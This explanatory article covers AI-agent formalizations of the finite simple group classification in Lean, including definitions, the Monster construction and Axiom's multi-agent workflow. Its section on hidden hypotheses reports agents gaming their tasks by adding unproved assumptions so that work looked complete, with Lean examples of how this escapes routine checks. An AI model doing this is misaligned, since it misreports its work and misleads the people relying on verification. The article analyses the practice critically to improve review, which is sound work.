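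The agents also found errors, including one in the list of subgroups of $\mathrm{PSL}(2,p^f)$ in Bertram Huppert's 1967 textbook. One entry consists of groups built from a normal subgroup of order $p^m$ and a cyclic group of order $t$. The printed condition is that $t$ divides both $(p^m-1)/d$ and $p^f-1$, where $d$ is 2 for odd $p$. The correct condition is that $t$ divides both $p^m-1$ and $(p^f-1)/d$. For example, $\mathrm{PSL}(2,9)$ is isomorphic to $A_6$, which contains the six-element group generated by $(1\,2\,3)$ and $(1\,2)(4\,5)$. This group has $m=1$ and $t=2$, but the printed condition allows only $t=1$ when $m=1$, and no other entry covers the group. The correct condition allows $t=2$. The agents found counterexamples to the printed statement, and a person then worked out the correction.

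The team gave the system three books. The agents found twelve more sources by following citations. Those twelve account for 680 of the 1,037 pages the agents consulted. Axiom's list of sources later grew in much the same way.

### The four theorems

The Tsinghua team's four main theorems all concern involutions or their absence. The first, Feit–Thompson, implies that a nonabelian finite simple group $G$ has involutions. The next two restrict how these involutions can lie in a Sylow 2-subgroup $S$ of $G$.

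Glauberman's $Z^*$ theorem says that if an involution $t$ in a Sylow 2-subgroup $S$ of a finite group $G$ is not conjugate in $G$ to any other element of $S$, then the image of $t$ in $G/O(G)$ commutes with everything. If $G$ is nonabelian and simple, $O(G)$ is trivial and only the identity commutes with everything, so every involution in $S$ is conjugate in $G$ to another element of $S$. In $A_5$, for instance, the three involutions in a Sylow 2-subgroup are conjugate to one another.

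The Brauer–Suzuki theorem shows that $G$ cannot be simple if $S$ is *generalized quaternion*, the only kind of noncyclic group of 2-power order with a single involution. Since $S$ cannot be cyclic either, it contains at least two involutions.

The Bender–Suzuki theorem, which identifies the simple groups with a strongly embedded subgroup, was the last of the four. Its formal proof uses 30,298 declarations from the project, plus those from Mathlib. The longest chain in which each declaration depends on the next has 458 steps, but half of the declarations have chains of at most two. Most of the work is therefore easy to divide among agents, although some must be done almost in sequence. The longest single run lasted 9.17 days and used 3.5 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

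These theorems are a small part of the classification. They omit the component branch, the quasithin groups and the identification of nearly every group on the list. In September, less than eight weeks before Axiom released a complete formalization, Yuan Zhou, a member of the team, told 科学网 that one was still a very long way off.

### What made the workflow effective

Nie and colleagues tested three parts of their method separately. Running proofs in parallel cut the elapsed time by 76.1%. Agents working on the same section of a book could share findings, such as relevant passages and useful Mathlib theorems. Sharing these cut the elapsed time by 26.5% and the number of tokens by 18.0%.

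The third test was a pilot study of translation review on ten source items. Six of the ten translations were correct without review, and nine were correct with feedback from a reviewing agent. All ten were correct when the reviewer used a checklist that another agent had revised based on earlier mistakes. That last gain is only one translation, which is too small to show that the revised checklist is better. The benefit of having a reviewer is more convincing because it fits the main project, where reviewers sent back 11 of the 14 sections in Peterfalvi's part of the odd order proof at least once.

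The sections of the repository that follow the two odd-order books come to about 573,000 lines. That is almost four times the length of the Rocq development, including all the Rocq libraries, even though the Lean project could draw on Mathlib for much of its basic algebra. Line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable.

In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, slides for a talk at Tsinghua in March, Testa (2026) described recent AI-written proofs as verbose, narrowly targeted and hard to maintain, and predicted that such code could not scale to the classification.

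### A second odd-order library

Yawara Ishida's Lean library proves the Feit–Thompson theorem independently. In the notes to *odd-order*, Ishida (2026) dates the finished proof to 15 July 2026 and calls it the first in Lean. AI agents wrote nearly all of it, working from the textbooks and consulting the Rocq code only for steps that the books leave out. Lean-eval accepted the proof the next day as the first solution to Morrison's challenge. This is a useful check because the benchmark tests the proof against a statement that Ishida did not write. Other people submitted solutions within days, including a port of the Rocq proof, and by early August the theorem had at least three Lean proofs.

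Ishida then set out to formalize the textbooks in full. An audit in August matched all 775 numbered results in three books with Lean statements or existing Mathlib theorems. The library has about 841,000 lines.

The Brauer–Suzuki theorem took more work than the textbooks suggest. When the Sylow 2-subgroup has order 8, the known proofs need modular character theory, which studies representations over fields whose characteristic divides the order of the group. One of the textbooks states this case without proof for that reason. Mathlib had no modular character theory, so the agents built it from another book in about 29,000 lines. They also showed that a certain hypothesis in a paper by Glauberman and Simon Norton cannot hold for the prime 3, which settled a question that had been open in print since 1993.

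Not everything in the library has had human review, and Ishida advises sceptical readers to compare the Lean statements with the books.

### Constructing the groups on the list

Höhn's atlas, which appeared in September 2026, covers the groups themselves. Its eight families are the cyclic and alternating groups, four of the six classical families, and two of the ten exceptional families, $G_2$ and the small Ree groups. Its fifteen sporadic groups are the Mathieu, Conway and Fischer groups together with McLaughlin, Higman–Sims, Suzuki and $J_2$. The other eleven sporadic groups were missing, including the Monster, the Baby Monster and the other three Janko groups.

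Each entry defines a group by a structure that the group preserves. $M_{24}$, for example, is the full symmetry group of the binary Golay code, an error-correcting code whose words have 24 digits. The largest Conway group comes from the symmetries of the Leech lattice, a regular arrangement of points in 24-dimensional space, with each symmetry and its negative treated as the same. The proofs of the groups' orders and simplicity use these descriptions.

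For $\mathrm{PSL}(n,q)$, Höhn proves simplicity with a criterion of Kenkichi Iwasawa. The group $G$ acts on the lines through the origin in $n$-dimensional space, and the criterion uses four facts about this action:

- Only the identity fixes every line.
- $G$ preserves no way of dividing the lines into blocks, except the two trivial ones (a single block, or one block per line).
- $G$ has no abelian quotient except the trivial group.
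- The subgroup that fixes a given line has an abelian normal subgroup $A$ whose conjugates generate $G$.

Let $N$ be any nontrivial normal subgroup of $G$. Put two lines in the same block if some element of $N$ carries one to the other. $G$ preserves this division into blocks, and $N$ moves at least one line, so there is only one block. Every element of $G$ is therefore a product $nh$, with $n$ in $N$ and $h$ fixing the given line. Conjugation by $h$ maps $A$ to itself, so all the conjugates of $A$ have the same image in $G/N$. These conjugates generate $G$, so $G/N$ equals that image and is abelian. By the third fact, $G/N$ is trivial, so $N=G$.

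The final step of each case in the classification needs constructions like these to identify the unknown group with one on the list. The classification also makes known groups easier to recognize. Höhn notes that, given the classification, a finite simple group is determined by its order and its number of conjugacy classes of involutions. For example, $A_8$ and $\mathrm{PSL}(3,4)$ both have order 20,160, but $A_8$ has two such classes and $\mathrm{PSL}(3,4)$ has one.

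### What Axiom took over

机器之心 reports that Axiom built on Mathlib, Tau Ceti and Qiuzhen-CFSG, with about 1.2 million lines coming from Qiuzhen-CFSG. The Tsinghua paper gives a lower figure because it describes the repository when its proofs were first completed, before later additions. Tau Ceti is a library in which AI agents write all the code and people direct and review the plans. It matters here mainly for its definitions of the simple groups. 机器之心 does not list Ishida's library or Höhn's atlas among the foundations.

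When one Lean project imports another, it can cite the imported theorems by name, and the kernel can check their proofs along with everything else. A proof ten times longer than necessary matters little to someone citing the theorem, apart from the time it takes to check. They need a useful statement whose definitions fit the new project. For example, the Tsinghua code has its own definition of a class function (a function that takes the same value on conjugate elements), and 6,016 of its other declarations refer to that definition, so a project with a different one could not use many of those results directly.

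Testa's prediction about scaling was wrong. Axiom used more than a million lines of AI-written code as part of the foundation for a project about 36 times as large. This does not resolve his concern about maintenance, because a correct and reusable proof can still be difficult to update when Mathlib changes.

The Tsinghua code makes up less than 3% of Axiom's 43.1 million lines, even if that total includes it. But its line count understates its value, because the proof of Feit–Thompson contains a chain of 430 dependent steps, which extra agents do little to speed up. One run of FormaTheoria took more than a third as long as Axiom's whole project. Still, starting without the proof would probably not have added months, because Axiom's agents could have assumed the theorem with a `sorry` and worked on the rest while others proved it.

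Nearly everything after these early theorems was new, including the component and characteristic 2 branches, the quasithin case, and the identification of each group. Axiom's agents also constructed the Monster and had proved it simple by 10 October, according to 机器之心. None of the earlier projects had tried to prove that the list is complete, so Axiom accurately describes its result as the first complete computer-checked proof.

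The citation that Cureton and colleagues suggest on the project's website lists the 31 contributors to Axiom's own project but none of the FormaTheoria paper's seven authors. Software citations often leave out the people who wrote imported code, but a mathematician who uses only this citation gives the Tsinghua team no credit for its part of the proof. Anyone who relies specifically on the formal proof of Feit–Thompson or Bender–Suzuki in Axiom's code should also cite Nie and colleagues.

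## Stating the classification in Lean

The Feit–Thompson theorem takes two lines to state in Lean, as the notes to *odd-order* show, because Mathlib already defines finite and solvable groups. Lean's *Brauer–Fowler theorem*, a page in a collection of formalization problems, notes that the Brauer–Fowler theorem needs no new definitions either. The classification needs a great many, because it concludes that a group is isomorphic to one of the groups on a list, and Lean cannot express this until someone has defined every group on the list. A mistake in one of these definitions would change the theorem, and the kernel could not detect it.

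### A statement without a proof

Seven years before Axiom's release, *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a Lean statement of the theorem, which van Doorn had written with three colleagues. It was a trial for Formal Abstracts, a planned database of theorems without proofs. The statement assumes that $G$ is a finite simple group and concludes that $G$ is in at least one of four classes: cyclic of prime order, alternating, Lie type or sporadic. The team wrote `omitted` in place of a proof. This axiom makes every proposition true, so the file proves nothing, but the team still had to define the four classes.

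For the groups of Lie type, the team used the general theory, which starts with a group of matrices over an infinite field of characteristic $p$ and a map $F$. In the simplest case, $F$ raises every matrix entry to the power $q$, where $q$ is a power of $p$, and the matrices it leaves unchanged are those with entries in the field with $q$ elements. Dividing this finite group by its centre usually gives a simple group, and for matrices of determinant 1 it gives $\mathrm{PSL}(n,q)$. Other matrix groups and other maps give the remaining families. The team defined a single structure with 14 components to cover all the families.

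The formalization defines the Leech lattice, from which seven of the sporadic groups come, as an even unimodular lattice in 24 dimensions with no vector of squared length 2. (Even unimodular means that there is one point per unit of volume, all inner products are whole numbers and all squared lengths are even.) Lean's choice axiom then picks a lattice that fits this description, and only the Leech lattice does. Van Doorn warned that such a description can easily require too little or too much. For example, if someone forgot the condition on squared length 2, Lean would still accept the definition, but it would refer to an unspecified one of the 24 even unimodular lattices in 24 dimensions.

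For the Monster and most of the sporadic groups unrelated to it, the team used presentations, which specify a group by generators and the relations between them. A presentation can be very short, but proving anything from it is hard. No general method can decide whether a presentation defines a finite group. When Wu (2024), in *The state of finite simple groups*, asked Lean users how far they had got with these definitions, Mario Carneiro replied that the hard part was proving that the Monster's presentation gives a finite group. Johan Commelin added that the 2019 statement covers only half of the classification. The other half is that all the groups on the list are simple and, as Wu noted, finite.

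### The statement Axiom proved

Axiom's headline statement takes up five lines in Tau Ceti. 机器之心 paraphrases it as follows: every finite simple group is isomorphic to some constructed group on the list. It has five parts:

- *Let $G$ be a group.* Nothing else about $G$ is given, such as a description by matrices or permutations.
- *Suppose that $G$ is finite.* There are infinite simple groups, and the theorem does not concern them.
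- *Suppose that $G$ is simple.* This has to exclude the trivial group, which is not on the list.
- *Then the list contains a group $L$.* The list covers the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, the groups of Lie type and the sporadic groups.
- *$L$ is isomorphic to $G$.* Some one-to-one correspondence between the two groups respects multiplication.

Mathlib already defines groups, finiteness, simplicity and isomorphism. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining the list of groups. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, examined what that definition depends on in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The file that contains the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 Tau Ceti files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, which is about 110 pages at 50 lines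 to a page. A reader can skip the rest, because a lemma about a group does not change what the group is.

When Buzzard wrote the post in November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. 机器之心 reports that Axiom's repository gives its review status as a self-assessment by the team. The maintainers of Tau Ceti say that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. AI reviewers check each contribution, following human-written instructions to look for mistranslated and vacuous statements. The maintainers expect trust to come later, as people prove more theorems about the definitions and connect them to other mathematics.

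### Exceptions and repetitions

The headline statement is only that every finite simple group is isomorphic to one on the list, so some mistakes about the range of a family do no harm. Höhn gives the exact exceptions for the families in his atlas. $\mathrm{PSL}(n,q)$ is simple unless $n=2$ and $q$ is 2 or 3. The symplectic group $\mathrm{PSp}(2r,q)$ is simple unless $(r,q)$ is $(1,2)$, $(1,3)$ or $(2,2)$. $G_2(q)$ is simple unless $q=2$. If a list includes these exceptions by mistake, the theorem stays true, because no simple group is isomorphic to a group that is not simple. But the theorem would be false if the list left out $\mathrm{PSL}(2,8)$, of order 504, which normally appears on it only once.

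Four of the non-simple family members contain a nonabelian simple group of index 2 or 3, which also has to be on the list:

| Family member | Order of the simple subgroup | Where else the subgroup appears |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{PSp}(4,2)$ | 360 | $A_6$ |
| $G_2(2)$ | 6,048 | $\mathrm{PSU}(3,3)$, a unitary group |
| ${}^2G_2(3)$, a small Ree group | 504 | $\mathrm{PSL}(2,8)$ |
| ${}^2F_4(2)$, a large Ree group | 17,971,200 | nowhere |

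The subgroup in the last row is the Tits group. A list made by defining each family by its general formula and then deleting the exceptions would omit it. Tau Ceti's list must contain it under some heading, since otherwise Axiom's theorem would be false.

Repetitions such as $A_8$ and $\mathrm{PSL}(4,2)$ don't make the theorem false either. A stronger theorem, that every finite simple group appears exactly once, would need a rule for removing duplicates. Some families overlap at infinitely many parameters unless the list restricts their ranges. For example, the symplectic groups $\mathrm{PSp}(4,q)$ are isomorphic to orthogonal groups in dimension 5 for every $q$. In the Groupprops list, any two families share only finitely many groups.

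### Defining a Mathieu group

Van Doorn's team defined the Mathieu groups using *Steiner systems*. The system for $M_{12}$ has 12 points and a collection of six-point blocks such that any five points lie together in exactly one block. $M_{12}$ is the group of all rearrangements of the points that carry blocks to blocks.

It is easy to write down such a system. Take the numbers from 0 to 10, with arithmetic that wraps around at 11, and add a point $\infty$. The nonzero squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and together with $\infty$ they form the first block. The others come from applying the maps

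$$z \mapsto \frac{az+b}{cz+d},$$

where $ad-bc$ is a nonzero square. This gives 132 blocks. Each contains six sets of five points, which makes 792, exactly the number of ways to choose five points from 12. A computer can check in an instant that no set of five occurs twice.

For any two ordered lists of five distinct points in this system, exactly one element of $M_{12}$ carries the first list to the second, so the group has order $12\cdot 11\cdot 10\cdot 9\cdot 8 = 95{,}040$. The elements that fix one chosen point form $M_{11}$, whose order is a twelfth of that, 7,920. This order agrees with the factorization $2^4\cdot 3^2\cdot 5\cdot 11$ in the table in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sporadic simple group*.

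### Constructing the Monster

A definition can describe a group without constructing it. Carneiro recalled once asking mathematicians how to state the classification, and some suggested defining a sporadic group as the simple group of a certain order. If the list defined the Monster this way, the theorem would be true, but one could prove it without showing that the Monster exists. A list of constructed groups avoids this problem.

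The Monster is too large to construct like $M_{12}$, because its smallest permutation representation needs about 10²⁰ points. Popov and Rastelli (2026), who built their own project on Axiom's definition, report in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* that the library instead defines the Monster through the Griess algebra. An algebra is a vector space whose vectors can be multiplied. The Griess algebra has dimension 196,884, and its product is commutative but not associative. The Monster is the group of all its automorphisms, the invertible linear maps $g$ with $g(xy)=g(x)g(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$.

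Axiom's version uses rational numbers and follows a simplified construction that John Conway published in 1985. The algebra is a sum of three spaces:

$$196{,}884 = 300 + 98{,}280 + 98{,}304.$$

The first consists of symmetric 24-by-24 matrices. The second has one dimension for each pair $\pm v$ of shortest vectors in the Leech lattice. The third has dimension $24\times 4{,}096$. The Golay code, which the construction uses throughout, also has 4,096 words.

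Most algebras have no automorphism except the identity, so we can learn almost nothing about the group from its definition alone. Some automorphisms are easy to find because they come from symmetries of the Leech lattice and preserve the three spaces. On paper, these form the smaller of the Monster's two kinds of involution centralizer, which contains less than a 10²⁷th of the group's elements. The rest come from combining these with one more automorphism, which mixes the three spaces. Axiom calls the group they generate together `Gmat`.

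The agents then had to prove that `Gmat` contains every automorphism of the algebra. Jacques Tits had proved this on paper in 1984. Axiom's proof uses a theorem that characterizes the Baby Monster, the second-largest sporadic group, by its local structure. Popov and Rastelli found that checking this one result involves building about 20,000 Lean modules. Eight days after the first agents started work, Axiom finished the proof that the Monster is simple.

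Popov and Rastelli write that the main risk in a project like this is "a true theorem about the wrong object". Their work helps rule that out for the Monster. They had already constructed the *moonshine module*, an infinite-dimensional algebraic structure from mathematical physics whose automorphism group should be the Monster. They proved that one level of it is Axiom's algebra with complex coefficients and the same product, and that the module and the algebra have isomorphic automorphism groups. They also proved that the module's automorphism group is finite, by showing that its elements permute a finite set of special vectors and that only the identity fixes them all.

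Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, also connected Axiom's Monster to the moonshine module. His project matched two formal versions of the Griess algebra with different coordinates and bases, and proved that the translation between them preserves the product. This proof would almost certainly have failed if Axiom's agents had got a sign wrong in the product. Guu points out that the comparison relies partly on the definition of the moonshine module, which someone also has to check. But separate mistakes in two such different constructions would be unlikely to produce isomorphic groups.

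### How a wrong statement can compile

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the general problem. The theorem is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The first definition below contains the same mistake as his example, and the second is correct.

```lean
def Misstated : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def Intended : Prop :=
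  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n →
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Both compile, but the first is false. In Lean the natural numbers `ℕ` include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ with $n=3$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the definition because a definition only has to be meaningful, and a false proposition is still meaningful. Someone trying to prove the proposition would discover the mistake.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is not discovered this way. Suppose the second definition also required $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be odd. The theorem would then have a one-line proof, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Guu gives an example of a mistake hidden in a definition. A library might define `IsPrime` to mean a prime greater than 3 and then correctly prove that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6. A reader who trusts the name would think the result applies to 2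 and 3.

Fermat's theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can find such a mistake in a minute. In larger projects, mismatches between code and theorem are common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. After an outside reviewer's report, Popov and Rastelli audited their own library and flagged 97 declarations, none of them main results, as vacuous because their assumptions refer to objects that cannot exist.

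### Whether the proof is evidence for the statement

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This is a good argument for most mistakes, although it sounds circular. If the list left out the Lyons group, or had a wrongly defined group in its place, the Lyons group would be a counterexample and nobody could prove the theorem. The exceptions are groups that appear twice. A mistake that affected only $\mathrm{PSL}(4,2)$ would go unnoticed because the isomorphic group $A_8$ is also on the list, but for the same reason it would not matter.

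The definitions of the sporadic groups, which Buzzard was worried about, are well protected against error. A reader can check that the list has 26 sporadic entries without understanding the constructions. If each entry defines a single group and no sporadic group belongs to any of the families, then the classification can be true only if each entry defines a different sporadic group. The worst remaining mistake would be that some of the groups have each other's names.

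The infinite families are less protected against mistakes in their definitions, because a family defined too broadly would make the theorem easier to prove. For example, if the definition of a group of Lie type included every group of matrices over a finite field, every finite group would be on the list, and the classification would take a few lines to prove. This is because every finite group is isomorphic to a group of permutation matrices, whose entries are all 0 or 1, and every field contains 0 and 1.

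The list probably does not have a gap this wide. Early in the project, agents repeatedly made theorems easier by adding unproved assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. Agents so ready to take shortcuts would probably not have written 43.1 million lines if a few lines had been enough. But a definition could be slightly too broad, just enough to cover one difficult case, and the length of the proof is not evidence against that. Someone with time to read only part of the 5,600 lines should therefore start with the families of Lie type.

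### Theorems that would settle the question

Commelin's missing half of the classification, that every group on the list is finite and simple apart from stated exceptions, would remove most of the remaining doubt. It would rule out a list that includes all groups of matrices, since most of them are not simple. Together with the headline theorem, it would show that the groups on the list are exactly the finite simple groups.

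Passing both tests would still not be quite enough, because a list defined as "all finite simple groups" would pass them. Each entry therefore needs a definite description, and a good test of that description is a theorem that gives the group's order in terms of its parameters. Checking the orders would also reveal any sporadic groups whose names were swapped, because the 26 orders are all different and easy to look up.

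In one important case, order does not distinguish groups from different families. For odd $q$ and $r$ at least 3, the symplectic group $\mathrm{PSp}(2r,q)$ has the same order as the simple orthogonal group in dimension $2r+1$, but they are not isomorphic because they have different numbers of conjugacy classes of involutions. When $r=3$, the orthogonal group has three and the symplectic group has two. Höhn counted these classes in Lean for every such $r$ and $q$, proving that the two groups are not isomorphic.

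Höhn's atlas also has order and simplicity theorems for all the groups it covers. These theorems are about his own definitions, so someone would still need to prove that his groups are isomorphic to the corresponding ones in Tau Ceti. Axiom's theorem provides part of this proof, since it implies that each of his groups, being finite and simple, is isomorphic to some group on Tau Ceti's list, but it does not identify which one. The same is true of Axiom's own model of the Monster.

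Höhn's atlas and Axiom's simplicity theorem for the Monster still leave out ten families of Lie type and ten sporadic groups. The families include the unitary groups, the Suzuki groups and all the groups of types $E_6$, $E_7$ and $E_8$. Höhn proposes to formalize a direct computation of the Monster's order that he has already made with Martin Seysen.

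## Dividing the proof among AI agents

According to 机器之心, Axiom started the project on 1 October 2026 by opening a Slack channel and drawing up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The first agents began work the next day. Axiom announced the finished proof on 26 October and says the project took 24 days, so it must have reached the last milestone between 24 and 26 October. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom's post about its next large formalization, gives the release date as 27 October, but the announcement is dated 26 October.

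### The plan

The project's website gives two milestone counts because it describes both the plan and the result. Cureton and colleagues say the initial blueprint they gave the agents had 108 milestones, while the site lists 100 beside the totals for the finished code. Some planned milestones presumably proved unnecessary or were merged with others as the route through the literature changed.

In formalization projects, a blueprint is an outline that lists the statements to prove and shows which depend on which. An agent can prove a statement while assuming the ones it depends on, so dozens of agents can start at once. The body of 虎嗅网's report credits the blueprint to Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, while the summary credits AxiomProver. Agents may well have helped to draft it, but people at Axiom chose to adopt it.

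The plan left most of the work undivided. The finished code has more than 5,000 declarations for each of the 380 tasks, and the agents had to decide what nearly all of them would be. Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) doubt that people can plan a detailed division of labour in advance, because large formalizations run into surprises such as gaps in the published proofs. They propose a market in which agents collect bounties for their work. Axiom kept a central plan but let its agents create more tasks as they worked, which avoids much of the difficulty of planning in advance.

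### How the agents shared the work

The agents claimed their tasks through GitHub Issues. GitHub is a website where programmers keep shared code, and an issue is an entry on a project's to-do list. When an agent claimed an issue, everyone else could see that the task was taken.

Lead agents split difficult arguments into parts. Other agents searched for existing results, which matters in a large code base because an agent that overlooks a lemma will prove it again, perhaps with a slightly different definition. Others wrote the Lean proofs. Reviewing agents examined the statements, since the kernel checks only proofs. Another group merged the finished work into a shared repository. Merging is a separate job because two pieces of code can each compile alone but fail together, for instance when one agent renames a lemma that another has just started to use.

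When an agent needed a theorem that nobody had proved in Lean yet, it could hand that theorem to another agent. For example, the argument that identifies $A_5$ from its involution centralizers relies on a theorem of Burnside's. An agent formalizing it could state the theorem in Lean, put `sorry` in place of the proof, and go on to count involutions while a second agent proved the theorem. The two agents need to agree only on the statement. If the second agent proves something weaker, the first agent's argument will no longer compile.

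AxiomProver, which coordinated this work, had previously worked mostly on single problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes it as an autonomous multi-agent system and reports that it solved eight of the twelve problems on the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. One solution took 110 minutes and came to 652 lines of Lean. Axios reports that, for some open research problems, the system has produced a complete proof on its own in about 24 hours.

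In work of that kind, the problem is fixed at the start and the lemmas have to serve only one proof, so it does not matter if they are clumsy or oddly stated. In the classification project, an agent might need a lemma that another agent wrote a week earlier for a different branch of the proof.

Axiom has not disclosed which language models the agents ran on. 机器之心 reports that the company used several and kept adjusting the mix. Some may be its own, since Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) mention that Axiom trains models in-house. The choice of models does not affect whether the proof is correct, but outsiders cannot tell without this information how much of the speed came from better models and how much from better organization.

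### Theorems with hidden hypotheses

Soon after the work began, Axiom found that agents were completing tasks by proving the wrong theorem. An agent that could not prove a statement would add an assumption that made it provable. 机器之心 compares this to certifying a bridge for heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough, without anyone inspecting them.

Suppose an agent has to prove that every finite group of even order contains an involution, the special case of Cauchy's theorem that the classification uses near its beginning. Only one assumption about $G$ is needed beyond its being a finite group, namely that 2 divides its order. An agent that is stuck might submit this:

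```lean
import Mathlib

theorem has_involution {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G]
    (even : 2 ∣ Nat.card G)
    (key : 2 ∣ Nat.card G → ∃ t : G, t ≠ 1 ∧ t * t = 1) :
    ∃ t : G, t ≠ 1 ∧ t * t = 1 :=
  key even
```

The assumption `even` belongs there, but `key` is what the agent had to prove: if 2 divides the order of $G$, then $G$ has a non-identity element $t$ whose square is the identity. The proof in the last line applies `key` to `even`.

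The kernel correctly accepts this. In Lean's logic, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here `key` is such a function and `even` is a proof of its hypothesis, so `key even` proves the conclusion. But the agent has proved only a useless statement that is true of every finite group $G$: if $G$ has even order, and if even order implies that $G$ contains an involution, then $G$ contains an involution.

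The usual checks for missing proofs do not catch the added hypothesis either. The file contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` lists nothing beyond the three standard axioms, because `key` is an assumption of this theorem, not an axiom.

Anyone reading the code above would notice `key`. It is harder to spot when it is part of a definition:

```lean
structure EvenOrderData (G : Type*) [Group G] : Prop where
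  even : 2 ∣ Nat.card G
  key : ∃ t : G, t ≠ 1 ∧ t * t = 1

theorem has_involution' {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G]
    (h : EvenOrderData G) : ∃ t : G, t ≠ 1 ∧ t * t = 1 :=
  h.key
```

The theorem now appears to have a single assumption, with a harmless name. To find the problem, a reader has to look up `EvenOrderData`, which may be in another file. Group theorists also bundle assumptions this way. A long paper often begins a section with a numbered hypothesis that lists half a dozen conditions on $G$ and holds until the end of the section. A faithful translation therefore contains many structures like this one, and a reviewer has to compare each condition with the paper to find the one the agent invented.

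In this example the added assumption is true, so another agent could prove it later and the code could be kept. An assumption can also fail for some of the groups the theorem is supposed to cover. For instance, an agent working on the component branch might assume that $O(C_G(t))$ lies inside $O(G)$ for every involution $t$. This holds in $A_9$ but not in $A_7$. The resulting theorem would be correct, but no one could apply it to an unknown group without first showing that the group has this property.

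This limits the damage, because an agent that applies `has_involution` to a group of order 60 has to supply a proof of `key` as well as a proof that 60 is even. If it has no proof of `key`, it can only add the same assumption to its own theorem, and whoever uses that theorem then faces the same choice. The assumption is passed from theorem to theorem until someone proves it or it reaches the headline statement. That statement assumes only that $G$ is a finite simple group, as Mathlib defines those terms, so an extra hypothesis can't be added there. By the end, every added assumption has therefore either been proved or belongs to a theorem that the final proof doesn't use.

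Axiom lost time because some tasks on its list looked complete but were not, and other agents had already built on them. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that rested on unproved assumptions and rescheduled the work.

A partial safeguard is to fix the statement before an agent starts and compare it with what the agent returns, as the Tsinghua team did with digital fingerprints. Axiom already had software for the comparison. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a cloud service for Lean, built because existing tools could compile many files in parallel but could not verify proofs at scale. Compiling a file shows that it contains no errors. Verifying a proof, as the paper uses the term, also means checking that it proves the requested statement. The service's documentation (Axiom Math, *AXLE*) lists a command for this and another that tries to disprove a statement,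 which could expose a false assumption. Two of the service's six authors are also contributors to the classification project.

But such a comparison needs a trustworthy statement to compare with. Axiom could have fixed the statements for its milestones, and perhaps for its 380 tasks, but the agents wrote most of the others while splitting up the proofs. If an agent adds an unwarranted assumption to a lemma at that stage, a second agent can prove the lemma exactly as stated and pass every automatic check, so catching the error takes a reviewer who knows what the lemma is for.

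### When checking was slower than writing

Agents wrote an average of about 1.8 million lines of code a day, and Lean could not check code fast enough to keep up. Rechecking old code was a bigger problem than checking new code.

Lean compiles a project file by file, and it can compile a file only after everything that file imports. When a file changes, Lean normally has to recompile every file that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Suppose 2,000 files depend on a basic file about centralizers, and each takes 30 seconds to compile. Recompiling them after one small change to the basic file takes almost 17 hours of processor time. If forty agents each have to recompile those files in their own copy of the project, the total rises to nearly 28 days.

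机器之心 reports that Axiom's engineers built a shared cache and set up parallel checking. The first machine to compile a file stores the result in the cache, and the other machines download it unless the file or something it depends on has changed. In the example, this cuts processor time from 28 days back to 17 hours. Parallel checking then shortens the wait. If the 2,000 files did not depend on one another, a hundred processors could do the 17 hours of work in ten minutes. But if 200 of the files form a chain in which each imports the one before, the chain alone takes 100 minutes, however many processors there are.

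Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives an idea of the hardware involved. Xena reports that when Buzzard tried to compile it, his own computer quickly ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That proof was already finished, whereas Axiom's code base ended up more than three times as long and dozens of agents were changing it throughout.

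Faster compilation solves only part of the problem, because the number of files to recompile depends on how often agents change the foundations. In its post on the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry that it formalized next, Axiom Math says that a code base of millions of lines needs clean abstractions and stable interfaces. Settling the basic definitions early is one way to get them. An agent that improves a definition in the third week may shorten its own proof but delay all the other agents by a day.

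### The Monster and the stall

On 10 October a message appeared in the Slack channel: "WE PROVED MONSTER IS SIMPLE." This was impressive after eight days of work, but an imperfect measure of progress towards the classification, because the headline statement must list the Monster but does not require a proof that it is simple.

Three days later, on 13 October, progress almost stopped. Dozens of agents wrote code all day and together completed one milestone. To finish in 24 days, they needed to average more than four a day. 机器之心 attributes the stall to the way Axiom had divided the work. The remaining tasks were large, each had many smaller unsolved tasks hidden within it, and the agents could not tell how much closer their new lemmas had brought them to finishing.

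The last step of the $A_5$ argument shows on a small scale how this happens. Let $g$ be the order of the group and $c$ the order of the centralizer of a certain subgroup of order 3. The conclusion that $g=60$ follows from four facts, each of which could be a separate task:

```lean
theorem order_sixty (g c : ℕ)
    (count : g = 16 * c + 12)
    (divides : c ∣ g)
    (odd : c % 2 = 1)
    (three : 3 ∣ c) : g = 60 := by
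  subst count
  have h : c ∣ 12 :=
    (Nat.dvd_add_right (Nat.dvd_mul_left c 16)).mp divides
  have bound : c ≤ 12 := Nat.le_of_dvd (by norm_num) h
  interval_cases c <;> omega
```

The proof follows the argument on paper, except that Lean finds $c=3$ by trying the possible values one at a time.

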